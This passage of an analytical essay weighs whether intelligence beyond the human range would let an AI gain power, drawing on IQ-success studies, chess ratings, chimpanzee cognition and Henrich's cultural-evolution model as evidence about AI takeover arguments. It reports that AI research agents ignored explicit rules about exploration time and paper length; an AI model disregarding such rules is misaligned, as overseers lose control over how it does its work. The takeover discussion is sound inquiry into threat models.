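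Yudkowsky describes a similar surprise in *Competent Elites* (2008). He had assumed that executives got to the top through charisma and flattery. Then he met the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, who criticized a weak analogy between nanotechnology and the immune system more thoroughly than Yudkowsky had planned to. Later he went to a gathering where about half the guests were chief executives. They struck him as smarter than most people, quicker to understand difficult topics, less prone to mistakes and more willing to adopt other people's suggestions. He was shocked by "the degree to which the world is stratified by genuine competence."

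This is weak evidence, as Yudkowsky himself says. He calls the sample "incredibly cherry-picked", since he only attends gatherings whose organizers would invite someone like him. Commenters added that a chief executive's job includes impressing people, so executives have been selected for seeming intelligent in conversation, which is how Yudkowsky was judging them. He also notes that he found the researcher Rodney Brooks formidable despite thinking little of his theories of AI, and he isn't sure what had impressed him.

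But his impression does not conflict with Patel's. In the worked example, people who are one in a million in success are more than ten times as likely as others to have an IQ above 130, and a visitor to a room full of them would notice. The room would also contain almost none of the world's most intelligent people, so someone looking for a genius there would be disappointed. Both observers could be describing the same group accurately, and we can't tell from either description how much intelligence contributed to the group's success.

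Yudkowsky guesses that what makes someone an executive is "functioning without recourse", which means getting the job done with nobody above them to take over or catch mistakes. A brilliant mathematician could entirely lack this ability. If Yudkowsky is right, it is one more trait besides intelligence that success depends on, although an AI developer could presumably train for it.

### Survivors and other selected samples

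The sceptical contributor to LessWrong argued that stories of clever people who changed the world suffer from survivorship bias, because millions of equally clever people achieved nothing similar. In the worked example, with a correlation of 0.3 between intelligence and success, a person with an IQ of 130 has about a 1 in 150,000 chance of being one in a million in success, so the sceptic is right that almost all such people fall short. But they are still about twenty times as likely to reach that level as a person with an IQ of 100, whose chance is about 1 in 3.2 million.

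Many clever people never became famous, which shows that intelligence is not sufficient for fame. It doesn't show that intelligence makes no difference. Testing that would require comparing success rates at different levels of intelligence. Looking only at winners, such as a foolish politician, leaves out the unknown number of equally foolish people who ran for office and lost.

A less obvious kind of selection can create a correlation that doesn't exist in the general population. Suppose that people become prominent if they have enough intelligence and charm combined, and that the two traits are unrelated in the population. Prominent people who have little of one trait must then have a lot of the other. Anyone who studies only prominent people will find that the more intelligent ones tend to be less charming, and may conclude that intelligence makes it harder to win people over. The familiar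 contrast between awkward scientists and charming politicians could arise partly in this way, because only famous members of the two professions come to mind, and people have to be outstanding at something to become famous.

People also sort themselves into professions by preference. A physics graduate who goes into politics is counted as a politician, so comparing physicists with politicians measures what people chose at least as much as what they were capable of. The conscription studies avoid this particular problem because the army tested almost every young man before he had a career.

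### The proxy reply applied to both sides

Using a famous entrepreneur's fortune as evidence of how powerful a more intelligent AI would be is the sceptic's mistake in reverse. In the worked example, an astonishing degree of success should raise one's estimate of a stranger's IQ from 100 to 121, not to 171. Even when other evidence clearly shows that a successful person is a genius, we can't tell from one life what that person would have achieved with the same luck but less intelligence.

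The proxy reply is much weaker against the large studies, which measured intelligence directly instead of guessing it from success. They support step 1 in a modest form. Among people, intelligence helps with education, work and income, but the effect is small compared with everything else that affects how a life goes. Using the proxy reply to dismiss the entire human record means ignoring these studies. The studies have also found no level of intelligence at which the benefit stops, and sceptics who cite them have to accept that.

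Intelligence can have a large effect on success even if the correlation between them is low. A correlation compares the effect of intelligence with the total variation in success, so it depends on how much people differ in intelligence and how much everything else varies. Suppose that each standard deviation of intelligence adds one unit of success, and that luck and all other factors together have a standard deviation of 3.18 units. The correlation is then 0.3. Even if a given increase in intelligence always added the same amount of success, the correlation would rise to 0.53 if people's intelligence varied twice as much, or fall to about 0.16 if the other factors varied twice as much instead.

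The correlations between human intelligence and success therefore describe how differences in intelligence matter within the human range, in economies where inheritance, health and chance vary a great deal. They are a good reason not to expect the most intelligent person in a country to be running it. But we can't use them to estimate what an agent would gain from a lead much larger than any one person has over another. To estimate that, we have to ask what holds human minds back.

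## Which limits of the human mind would an AI escape?

Even the most talented people have brains that must fit inside a skull, need sleep, and take about two decades of learning before they can do professional work well. An AI might escape some of these limits.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence from quality superintelligence. The first can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. The second is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, somewhat as people are smarter than chimpanzees. A mind could have the speed without the quality. The writer Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would ever arrive at a human insight, and it is hard to see why it would.

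### Six cognitive limits

By one measure, people think slowly. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister estimated that people manage about 10 bits per second, on average, in activities such as typing, reading, memorizing digits and solving a Rubik's cube. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate counts only choices that change the outcome of the task, so which key a typist presses counts, but how hard does not. A fast typist makes about ten keystrokes a second, and each letter of English carries only about one bit because the letters before it make it easy to guess. The senses take in far more, about a billion bits per second.

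Other researchers dispute the figure. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a rate of about 39 bits per second for speech across 17 languages. It also cites Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Even 39 bits per second is slow for a machine. Commercial language models can write fifty words a second, compared with the typist's two. But a model may need pages of written reasoning to work out something that a person sees at a glance, so writing speed is an imperfect measure of thinking speed.

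Working memory, the information a person can keep in mind while using it, is also small. The classic estimate is seven items, give or take two. According to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*, the limit falls to about four when people can't rely on long-term memory or group items together. Grouping helps because a familiar group takes up only one place. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments in which people who could not silently rehearse a list remembered about three chunks, whether each chunk was one word or a well-learned pair. Psychologists still disagree about how to define and measure the capacity (*Modelling Working Memory Capacity*), but none of the estimates is large.

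A language model's closest equivalent to human working memory is its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. In leading systems, the window is longer than most novels. But nobody has shown that a model can combine everything in the window as well as a person combines three or four things they have in mind.

Tiredness is another human limit. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky calculates that if an important insight takes five minutes, a person who sleeps eight hours a night has time for 5,760 of them a month, but nobody comes close to that number. An AI doesn't get tired, but it can still lose track of a long task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two AI agents (language models that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves) six days to write a research paper. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration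 but stopped after five. Both ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be, and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

People also have only one lifetime to learn in. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) estimates that someone who read two books a week for 70 years would finish 7,280. At 80,000 words each, those books would contain about 580 million words, whereas developers train large language models on trillions. People also forget much of what they learn, as the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. But a child learns to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs, and most models learn nothing lasting after training unless their developers train them again or give them notes to consult. No one has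 yet shown that an AI could learn a new job from a few months of experience, as a good employee does.

The shortage of time also limits how many fields a person can learn. Few people master both contract law and organic chemistry, but a single model can answer hard questions about both. Such a model might notice connections that specialists miss, though wide reading doesn't guarantee this. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents' literature reviews impressed the researchers who had set the questions. But the agents' finished papers engaged only shallowly with earlier work, and cited 36 and 16 sources where the researchers' own papers cited 69 and 52.

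Brain size may be the hardest limit for people to escape, because a baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis and the brain needs a steady supply of energy. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* gives an upper bound on the brain's storage of about 10¹⁴ synapses (the connections between neurons) times about 5 bits each, or roughly 60 terabytes. Developers can build larger AI systems by buying more chips. The biggest models with published sizes have about a trillion adjustable numbers, or about one for every hundred synapses, and already recall more facts than any person. So size doesn't simply determine knowledge across brains and computers, and nobody knows how much better at reasoning a warehouse-sized system could become.

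Most of these differences make an AI faster, better read and less tired than a person. They are good evidence that an AI could reach what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence, but much weaker evidence that it could reach what he calls quality superintelligence.

### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky thinks the quality of thinking could go far beyond ours. He draws a scale of intelligence on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left, with the last two almost touching, and the line continues far to the right. People tend to put the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends. He puts them close together because, he argues, they have the same brain parts in the same arrangement and differ by minor genetic adjustments. If he is right, studies of intelligence and success all compare nearly identical people, and reveal little about a mind far outside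 their range.

When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing in 2006, he told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right." The research group AI Impacts has since collected evidence that supports Hofstadter, at least for particular skills. If the human range were narrow, an AI that reached the level of a poor human player should soon overtake the best one. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), along with similar articles on Go and ImageNet, found that AI usually took decades to cross the human range.

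| Skill | Starting level | Level reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | 49 years |
| Checkers | Respectable amateur, 1952 | World class, 1994 | About 40 years |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

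Labelling photographs is the exception. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at what a picture shows. Five volunteers, not all of them patient, had a median error rate of 19%. A program beat that in 2012 with 15.3%, and by 2015 another had reached 4.5%, slightly better than the 5.1% of a person who had practised. But few people label photographs for fun, so nobody knows how well a gifted human labeller could do, and the full human range may be wider than this.

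Years are also an awkward unit for measuring ability. How long a field takes to get from one level to another depends on how many people work on it and how fast their computers improve. A chess beginner differs from a champion mostly in having played less chess, so the 49 years don't measure a difference in raw intelligence. A fairer test would compare people who had all practised equally. AI Impacts acknowledges that general intelligence may behave differently from games because it depends less on training.

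In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, AI Impacts rejects the argument from similar brains. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, some of which impair the brain, so we should expect people to vary in intelligence however easy or hard it is to improve on a brain. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but this doesn't tell us how hard the machine was to design or how to make it better. By this reasoning, variation in human intelligence is poor evidence of how hard it is to improve on a brain.

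Scott Alexander, in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), worries that this leaves too much unexplained. Even taking mutations into account, the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than the difference between an average person and Einstein. Another explanation he considers is that brains have purpose-built hardware for the tasks they evolved to do but have to improvise at others, such as chess, and people may vary enormously at the improvised ones.

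The two sides are partly measuring different things. Yudkowsky is describing how similar the designs of human brains are, while AI Impacts is describing how differently people perform. Both can be right, because small differences in design can produce large differences in performance. A wide human range also doesn't imply that the best humans are near the limit of what is possible. In chess, AI Impacts puts beginners at around 800 on the standard rating scale and the highest human rating ever at 2882, a range of about 2,100 points. Programs took a long time to cross that range, but they kept improving afterward. The first program to pass the best human had a rating of 2902 in 2006, and by 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558.

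### Extrapolating beyond the smartest people

Within the range that tests can measure, more intelligence brings modestly more success. That trend doesn't show whether an AI beyond that range would gain modest or enormous power, because the effect of added intelligence could change there. Someone who had only seen water between 20°C and 90°C could measure precisely how much it expands with each degree and still not know that it boils. The benefits could also level off or reverse, as they do when a plant gets too much fertilizer.

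In the earlier example with made-up units, intelligence and success correlate at 0.3, so someone one standard deviation above average in intelligence does better than a randomly chosen person of average intelligence about 59% of the time. Consider a hypothetical agent ten standard deviations above average, whose luck varies as much as anyone else's. If success keeps rising with intelligence in a straight line, the agent does better than a person of average intelligence about 99% of the time. If the benefit stops at two standard deviations, it does better only 67% of the time. The human data would look nearly the same in both cases, because so few people are more than two standard deviations above average.

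Chess is a case where we can see what happens outside the human range. Players have Elo ratings, which go up when they win and down when they lose. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. With equal ratings the exponent is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, so the weaker player still has plenty of good days. With a lead of 400 points the exponent is −1, and the score is 1/1.1, or 0.91. With a lead of 800 points it is 1/1.01, or 0.99. The program rated 3558 had a lead of 676 points over the best human rating, for an expected score of about 0.98, although programs and people earn their ratings against different opponents and the comparison is therefore rough.

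Chess players win through a combination of many skills, but a single rating can still summarize their ability because results are mostly consistent: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. In Yudkowsky's parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a club player named Mr. Humman argues that chess ability can't be a single number, because one player is good at openings and another at endgames. He gives himself a 40% chance against a master rated 2400, which would require a rating of about 2330, and loses badly.

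Patel objects to any reasoning from games. He argues that games such as Go and Diplomacy give people the wrong intuitions about power because their designers set out to isolate and reward strategic reasoning, whereas real power comes mostly from authority and trust.

This objection seems right about what we can conclude from chess. Chess players start with equal pieces, see the whole board, and never roll dice, so almost nothing can hide a difference in skill. Politicians start with very unequal resources, and even in chess, a much stronger player who begins without a queen may lose. An Elo rating measures success at chess, not raw intelligence, so we can't use the formula to work out how much smarter an agent would have to be to make up for having no authority. The example does show that a skill which decides little between near-equals can decide almost everything across a large gap, but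 we would need evidence from politics and business to know whether anything similar happens there.

### Better at mathematics than at research

A chess program that beats every grandmaster can't book a train. Current language models can do far more, but their abilities are still uneven, so it's hard to say how far above or below people they are.

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. According to QbitAI's article *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best systems.

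Kirgis and colleagues' agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. Each received the central question of a paper that its human authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. Each agent had six days, and $3,000 to spend on running the model and extra computing power for experiments. The human authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

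The agents did all of the engineering. They fixed crashing computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected them to get stuck on errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, then dropped the most ambitious ones after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial data. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later found, but the agents mostly added caveats when they should have started again.

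Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the questions in their own way. A rerun of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways, so the problem was probably not limited to one model. But both models are older than Astra, and some of the contrast with FrontierMath may just be due to a few months of progress. The tasks also differ, since a FrontierMath problem has a definite answer and someone else has already decided it is worth solving. The agents had to judge what evidence would settle their question and when an approach had failed. Such judgment resembles the "functioning without recourse" that Yudkowsky thought he saw in executives, and it is probably closer to what gaining power requires than solving a problem set by someone else.

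Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but deny that there is any non-arbitrary way to weight all the possible goals and environments to produce a single score. On their view, a silly mistake doesn't prove that an AI lacks intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't prove that people lack it, and a brilliant result on one kind of test doesn't prove that the AI would do as well on other kinds.

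Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* that intelligence isn't one quantity and that more of it may not always translate directly into more power. But they see no reason why these complications should stop AI near the human level, and they point out that people outclass chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't one quantity either. *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?* adds that it is silly to call two siblings equal if one is better at one thing and the other is better at two thousand.

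That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an AI's advantage must be meaningless because we can't put a number on it. But counting skills doesn't tell us what an agent can get done, because a project may depend on the one skill the agent lacks. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any of them fails. An agent that succeeds at nine steps 99% of the time, and at the tenth only 10% of the time, will finish about one project in eleven. A person in that position would normally find a colleague who was good at the tenth step.

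## How much of human achievement comes from cooperation?

The cooperation reply depends on the premise that even very clever people accomplish little alone. If human power instead comes mainly from the quality of individual brains, a much better artificial brain should be powerful even without colleagues.

In *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky credits human achievement to the brain. Five million years ago, he writes, animals fought with teeth, claws, shells and venom, and no species was winning outright. Then creatures appeared that had none of these. A sensible observer would have judged them harmless, because their fingers were too weak to break a tree, they had no steel to pick up, and their bodies could not produce enough heat to melt metal. Yet their descendants walked on the Moon, and Yudkowsky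 concludes that it takes a serious failure of imagination to think intelligence can do so little.

His essay compares humans with lions and wolves, but a common version of the argument uses chimpanzees, which are much closer to us. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post that later questions the comparison, fairly summarizes this version as saying that humans are a bit like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and that humans control the future of life on Earth, including that of chimpanzees. An AI with a similar lead over us might then control our future.

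Humans' power over chimpanzees depends on cooperation as well as intelligence. The people who decide what happens to chimpanzees have rifles, fences, roads and wildlife ministries, and none of them could have made all of those alone. A lone, unarmed human who met an adult chimpanzee in a forest would not be in control.

### What chimpanzees lack

Critics of the comparison think human power comes mostly from language and cumulative culture. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls the difference between humans and chimpanzees a "zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". Humans use symbolic language and build on earlier inventions, while chimpanzees barely do either. An AI could do both better than we do, but it couldn't be the first to do them.

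The timing of human history supports the critics. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people lived in small bands and used tools of stone, wood and bone. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, and steam engines appeared about 300 years ago. The growth of collective knowledge explains factories and aeroplanes better than any improvement in brains over those last 300 years. Collective knowledge is the skills and information that a society holds and passes on, and no single member has all of it.

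Grace illustrates this with two imaginary people. Alice, a Stone Age genius, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America, can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from intelligence, mostly that of the many people who lived between Alice and him, but he also has banks, phones and many strangers to trade with. Grace estimates that human-level intelligence achieves "nearly nothing" without all this.

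The example explains the difference between Alice and Bob, but not the difference between Bob and a chimpanzee. A chimpanzee raised in Bob's house would be surrounded by the same collective knowledge but unable to absorb most of it. So human brains must have something that chimpanzee brains lack, and it matters for the argument whether that is greater general intelligence or a particular talent for learning from others.

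Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these two possibilities in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same tests, which took three to five hours in all, to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tested skills for dealing with the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward as it moves or judging which of two amounts is larger. Others tested social skills, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze or working out what an adult was trying to do. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds.

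| Tests | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tests | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tests | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children were no better than the chimpanzees at the physical tests overall, but about twice as good at the social ones. The largest difference was in learning from a demonstration, the skill a species would need to accumulate knowledge.

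There are several reasons to be careful with this striking result. The apes may have been at a disadvantage because humans tested them and made the gestures they had to read, though Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies found no significant effect of using a human partner instead of an ape. The children also did better on three of the four physical tests that involved cause and effect. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the special human ability may be a broader one, for understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. Finally, adult humans can do a great deal of physical reasoning that no chimpanzee can, and we can't tell from a study of toddlers how much of that comes from schooling and how much from further brain development.

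If toddlers and chimpanzees reason about objects equally well, then social learning is probably much of the reason that only the toddlers can grow up to be engineers. Comparing humans with chimpanzees would then be a poor guide to how much an AI would gain from being better at physics.

### Do larger societies become more skilled?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) gives a mathematical account of how collective knowledge grows and how a society can lose it, with Tasmania as its main case. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' toolkit had only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of those plus hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets, spear-throwers and sewn bark canoes. One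 Tasmanian site had one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago it had one for every fifteen, and after about 3,500 years ago it had none.

In Henrich's model, everyone in a population tries to copy its most skilled member. Most people fall short, because they misremember a step or misunderstand what they saw, but a few get lucky and surpass the person they copied. The next generation then copies the best of those. The average skill changes in each round by

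$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

where

- $\Delta \bar{z}$ is the change in average skill, which is positive when the population is improving;
- $\alpha$ (alpha) is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, so it is large for skills that are hard to learn;
- $\beta$ (beta) is how much the copies differ from one another;
- $N$ is the number of people who learn from one another, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm.

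Average skill holds steady when the two terms cancel, at $N = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$ learners. A skill with $\alpha$ = 7 and $\beta$ = 1 needs about 616 learners, and a slightly harder one with $\alpha$ = 8 needs about 1,674. Henrich estimates that isolated Tasmania had around 800 learners for a given craft. In a group of that size, the first skill would slowly improve, but the second would decay until people gave it up for something simpler, even if they remained just as intelligent.

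The model also implies that each additional person helps less than the one before. With $\beta$ = 1, a population of 800 can sustain skills up to a difficulty of about 7.3. A population of eight billion, ten million times as large, could sustain skills up to about 23.4, but only if all eight billion could watch and copy the same expert.

Henrich argues against the alternative explanation that Tasmanians gave up tools that were not worth making in a cold, wet place. He compares them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived farther south in a similar climate and hunted similar animals, but had bows, harpoons, nets, sewn clothing and proper canoes. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

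Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the history. According to them, bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people in small societies seek out the best expert, since many studies find that children learn mostly from their parents.

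Henrich had partly anticipated that last objection. If people copy their parents most of the time and the best expert only occasionally, his formula still predicts change in the same direction, but more slowly. If they never look for the expert, population size stops mattering, as simulations cited by Vaesen and colleagues also show. So the model applies only if some people recognize skill and try to copy it, which is plausible for fishing nets but hard to verify for people who lived 5,000 years ago.

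Comparisons between living or recently recorded societies should be more informative, but they disagree. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten Pacific island groups at about the time of European contact. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, they scored a stick for prying clams off a reef as one unit and a bamboo crab trap with sixteen working parts as sixteen. Islands with fewer people had simpler fishing gear. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) found the same pattern in forty farming and herding groups, where population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39% in their total number of parts.

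Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Two supported an effect of population size and six did not. Four of the six found that toolkits depended only on how risky the environment was. Even the two favourable results might come from specialization, because larger societies can support full-time blacksmiths and carpenters, who get better through practice. In *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, the anthropologist Dwight Read argues that the Pacific data don't support Henrich's model either. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (2023) mentions, as a possible compromise, that population size may matter more among food producers than among hunter-gatherers.

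Laboratory experiments haven't settled whether larger groups develop better technology. According to *Complexity and technological evolution*, a study by Maxime Derex and colleagues found that group size affects whether people keep a technology that takes many steps to produce. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) found the opposite of what Henrich's model predicts. Volunteers made paper planes after seeing the planes of one, two or four people from the previous "generation". Among them, flight distance improved over the generations only for those who saw one person's planes, and by about as much as it did for people who worked alone. Those who saw more planes had better ones to copy but didn't benefit, perhaps because comparing them overloaded their working memory. That is a human cognitive limit, so an AI might do better with four examples than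 with one.

Both sides of this dispute accept that people build on what earlier generations learned, and the evidence for that is very good. They disagree about how much population size matters. The evidence that doubling the number of people makes a society noticeably more capable is mixed, at least for small societies with simple tools.

### Why researchers work in teams

The value of collaborators is easier to study in modern science, because papers and patents list their authors. Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007). The average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Papers by teams were also cited more than papers by single authors, and this gap grew over time. Some of the gap may exist because good researchers attract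 collaborators, so it doesn't prove that joining a team improves anyone's work.

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Benjamin Jones offers an explanation for the trend. As knowledge accumulates, each new researcher has more to learn before reaching the frontier. They can study for longer or learn a narrower field, and Jones finds signs of both, since inventors are older at their first patent than they used to be and switch fields less often. Experts with narrower knowledge then need one another to finish projects that span several fields.

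If Jones is right, people form teams partly because human lifetimes are short, and that reason for teams applies less to an AI that has read the literature of every field. But some projects would still involve more work than one worker can do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years. Grace points out that hiring John von Neumann, whose intelligence was legendary, "did not reduce it to an afternoon". She therefore thinks it is a mistake to expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to produce better weapons than such a project could. In her view, the AI should be compared with the whole project, which makes the expectation "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

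Grace allows for an exception. Suppose that several people can solve mathematics problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Adding more people who are stuck at 9 wouldn't help much, so the first AI to solve a problem of difficulty 10 would pass the best individual and all of humanity at once. This may be why AI systems have overtaken people on very hard mathematics problems before most kinds of large project. How much one mind can achieve alone depends on whether the task needs one very good idea or a very large number of adequate ones. Most of the things that give people power over the world, such as armies, companies and power grids, need a very large number of adequate ideas.

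### Clever countries and poor inventors

Patel, drawing on the economist Garett Jones, notes that IQ is only modestly related to a person's income, as the studies of individuals found, but that a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well the country does. Patel explains this by spillovers, which are benefits that go to people other than the one who produces them. A person's savings, for example, may pay for a machine that raises someone else's wages. Patel says smarter societies save more, cooperate more, and can coordinate to build things like space shuttles and semiconductors.

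Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty and lies in an unmarked grave. Britain had many people like him, and Patel thinks this helped it build an empire, even though Trevithick gained little from his work. If that is typical, studies of income greatly underestimate what intelligence produces, because they count only the part that the intelligent person keeps.

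One example may not be typical, and the national IQ figures are much weaker evidence than they look. Many comparisons use tables that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen began publishing in 2002. Critics have found that many entries come from small or unrepresentative samples, and where a country had no test results, the compilers estimated its average from those of its neighbours. Better data still wouldn't establish the direction of causation. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) estimated in a large meta-analysis that an extra year of schooling adds one to five IQ points. Rich countries have more schooling, better food and less childhood disease, so wealth could produce high scores at least as easily as high scores produce wealth. Average scores in many countries also rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain.

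Another problem is that correlations between averages tend to be higher than correlations between individuals even without spillovers, because averages are less noisy. In the earlier made-up example, each standard deviation of intelligence adds one unit of success, and luck and everything else vary by 3.18 units, so the correlation is 0.3. Suppose several countries have a million people each, and their average intelligence varies by 0.3 standard deviations. If luck and the other factors are independent from person to person, they almost completely cancel out within each country. Their average varies by only 3.18 divided by the square root of a million, or about 0.003 units. The correlation between the national averages is then above 0.999, even though nobody in the example benefits from other people's intelligence.

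Wars, laws and harvests affect whole countries, so real luck isn't independent from person to person. But the example shows that we can't infer spillovers from a high national correlation alone. A better test is whether an extra IQ point goes with a larger percentage rise in income when we compare countries than when we compare people. Garett Jones has argued that the rise is much larger between countries. Even if he is right, good schools and honest courts could be raising both scores and incomes.

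Inventions still have spillovers, and the evidence for them doesn't depend on national IQ scores. Billions of people have benefited from steam engines without paying inventors such as Trevithick. But we can't use the national data to estimate how large these benefits are per IQ point.

The Trevithick case may fit AI systems better than it fits most inventors. Grace expects people to own AI systems, sell their work and keep the proceeds, since an AI does not need wages to do what its developers trained it to do. An AI could then produce enormously valuable research and gain almost no power from it, unless it also ran the firm.

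### Cooperation takes intelligence too

People who side with Yudkowsky have a good reply to much of this. They argue that human minds made language, trade, schools and governments, so crediting culture for human power still means crediting something human minds made. When people object that success takes more than intelligence, Yudkowsky answers that they talk "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain". Humans also invented guns, and money exists because humans imagined it and go on believing in it.

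This seems right as a claim about the species. Chimpanzees also live in groups, and Herrmann and colleagues accept that some apes pass on behaviour socially, but no group of apes has built anything like a city. Henrich describes cumulative culture as the joint product of human cognitive abilities and social conditions, such as the number of people who learn from one another. We therefore can't sensibly attribute 50% or 80% of human achievement to cooperation. People needed human brains to make discoveries worth passing on, but if they had had nobody to pass them on to, each genius would have lived about as well as Alice.

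But the reply doesn't show that more intelligence than ours would bring proportionally more power. The ability to absorb culture might work like literacy, where learning to read makes an enormous difference and going from reading well to reading superbly makes a much smaller one. Or a much better mind might find ways to cooperate that are as far beyond governments and markets as those are beyond a troop of apes. The comparison with chimpanzees fits both possibilities, because it covers only the step humans have already taken.

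### Knowledge, labour and consent

People depend on others for inherited knowledge, labour and consent, and an AI does not share these three needs equally. Consent here includes trust, permission and obedience. Someone who wants to build a bridge needs to know what earlier engineers learned about how bridges stay up. They also need crews to pour the concrete, and a landowner, a bank and a planning office to agree. A person can have any one of these without the others. An engineer alone on a desert island still has the knowledge, and a prince who knows nothing about bridges can have both the crews and the permission.

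AI systems already have most of the inherited knowledge, because their developers train them on a large share of what people have written, so Alice's situation is a poor model for theirs. But some knowledge isn't in writing. Grace mentions habits that people pick up by living among others, and the knowledge built into a factory, which the owner can use without being able to explain it. Henrich describes how people in Tierra del Fuego made arrows in fourteen steps, with seven tools and four kinds of wood. An anthropologist wrote the procedure down in 1928, but small errors in straightening the wood or attaching the feathers ruin the arrow, and someone following the description would probably ruin many. Much laboratory and factory work today may be just as hard to learn from a written description. Grace thinks AI systems could learn such things as people do, if people give them the same opportunities.

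This inheritance also doesn't put an AI ahead of humans in the way that it put humans ahead of chimpanzees, because humans have it too. Grace similarly argues that someone twice as smart as everyone else doesn't get to use technology that is twice as good, and can only buy a larger share of what is already for sale. An AI's advantage would have to come from using the inheritance better than people do.

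Reading about other people's work doesn't give an AI their labour. A model that knows how to build a bridge still needs concrete and a crew to build one, and a single instance has limited time to think.

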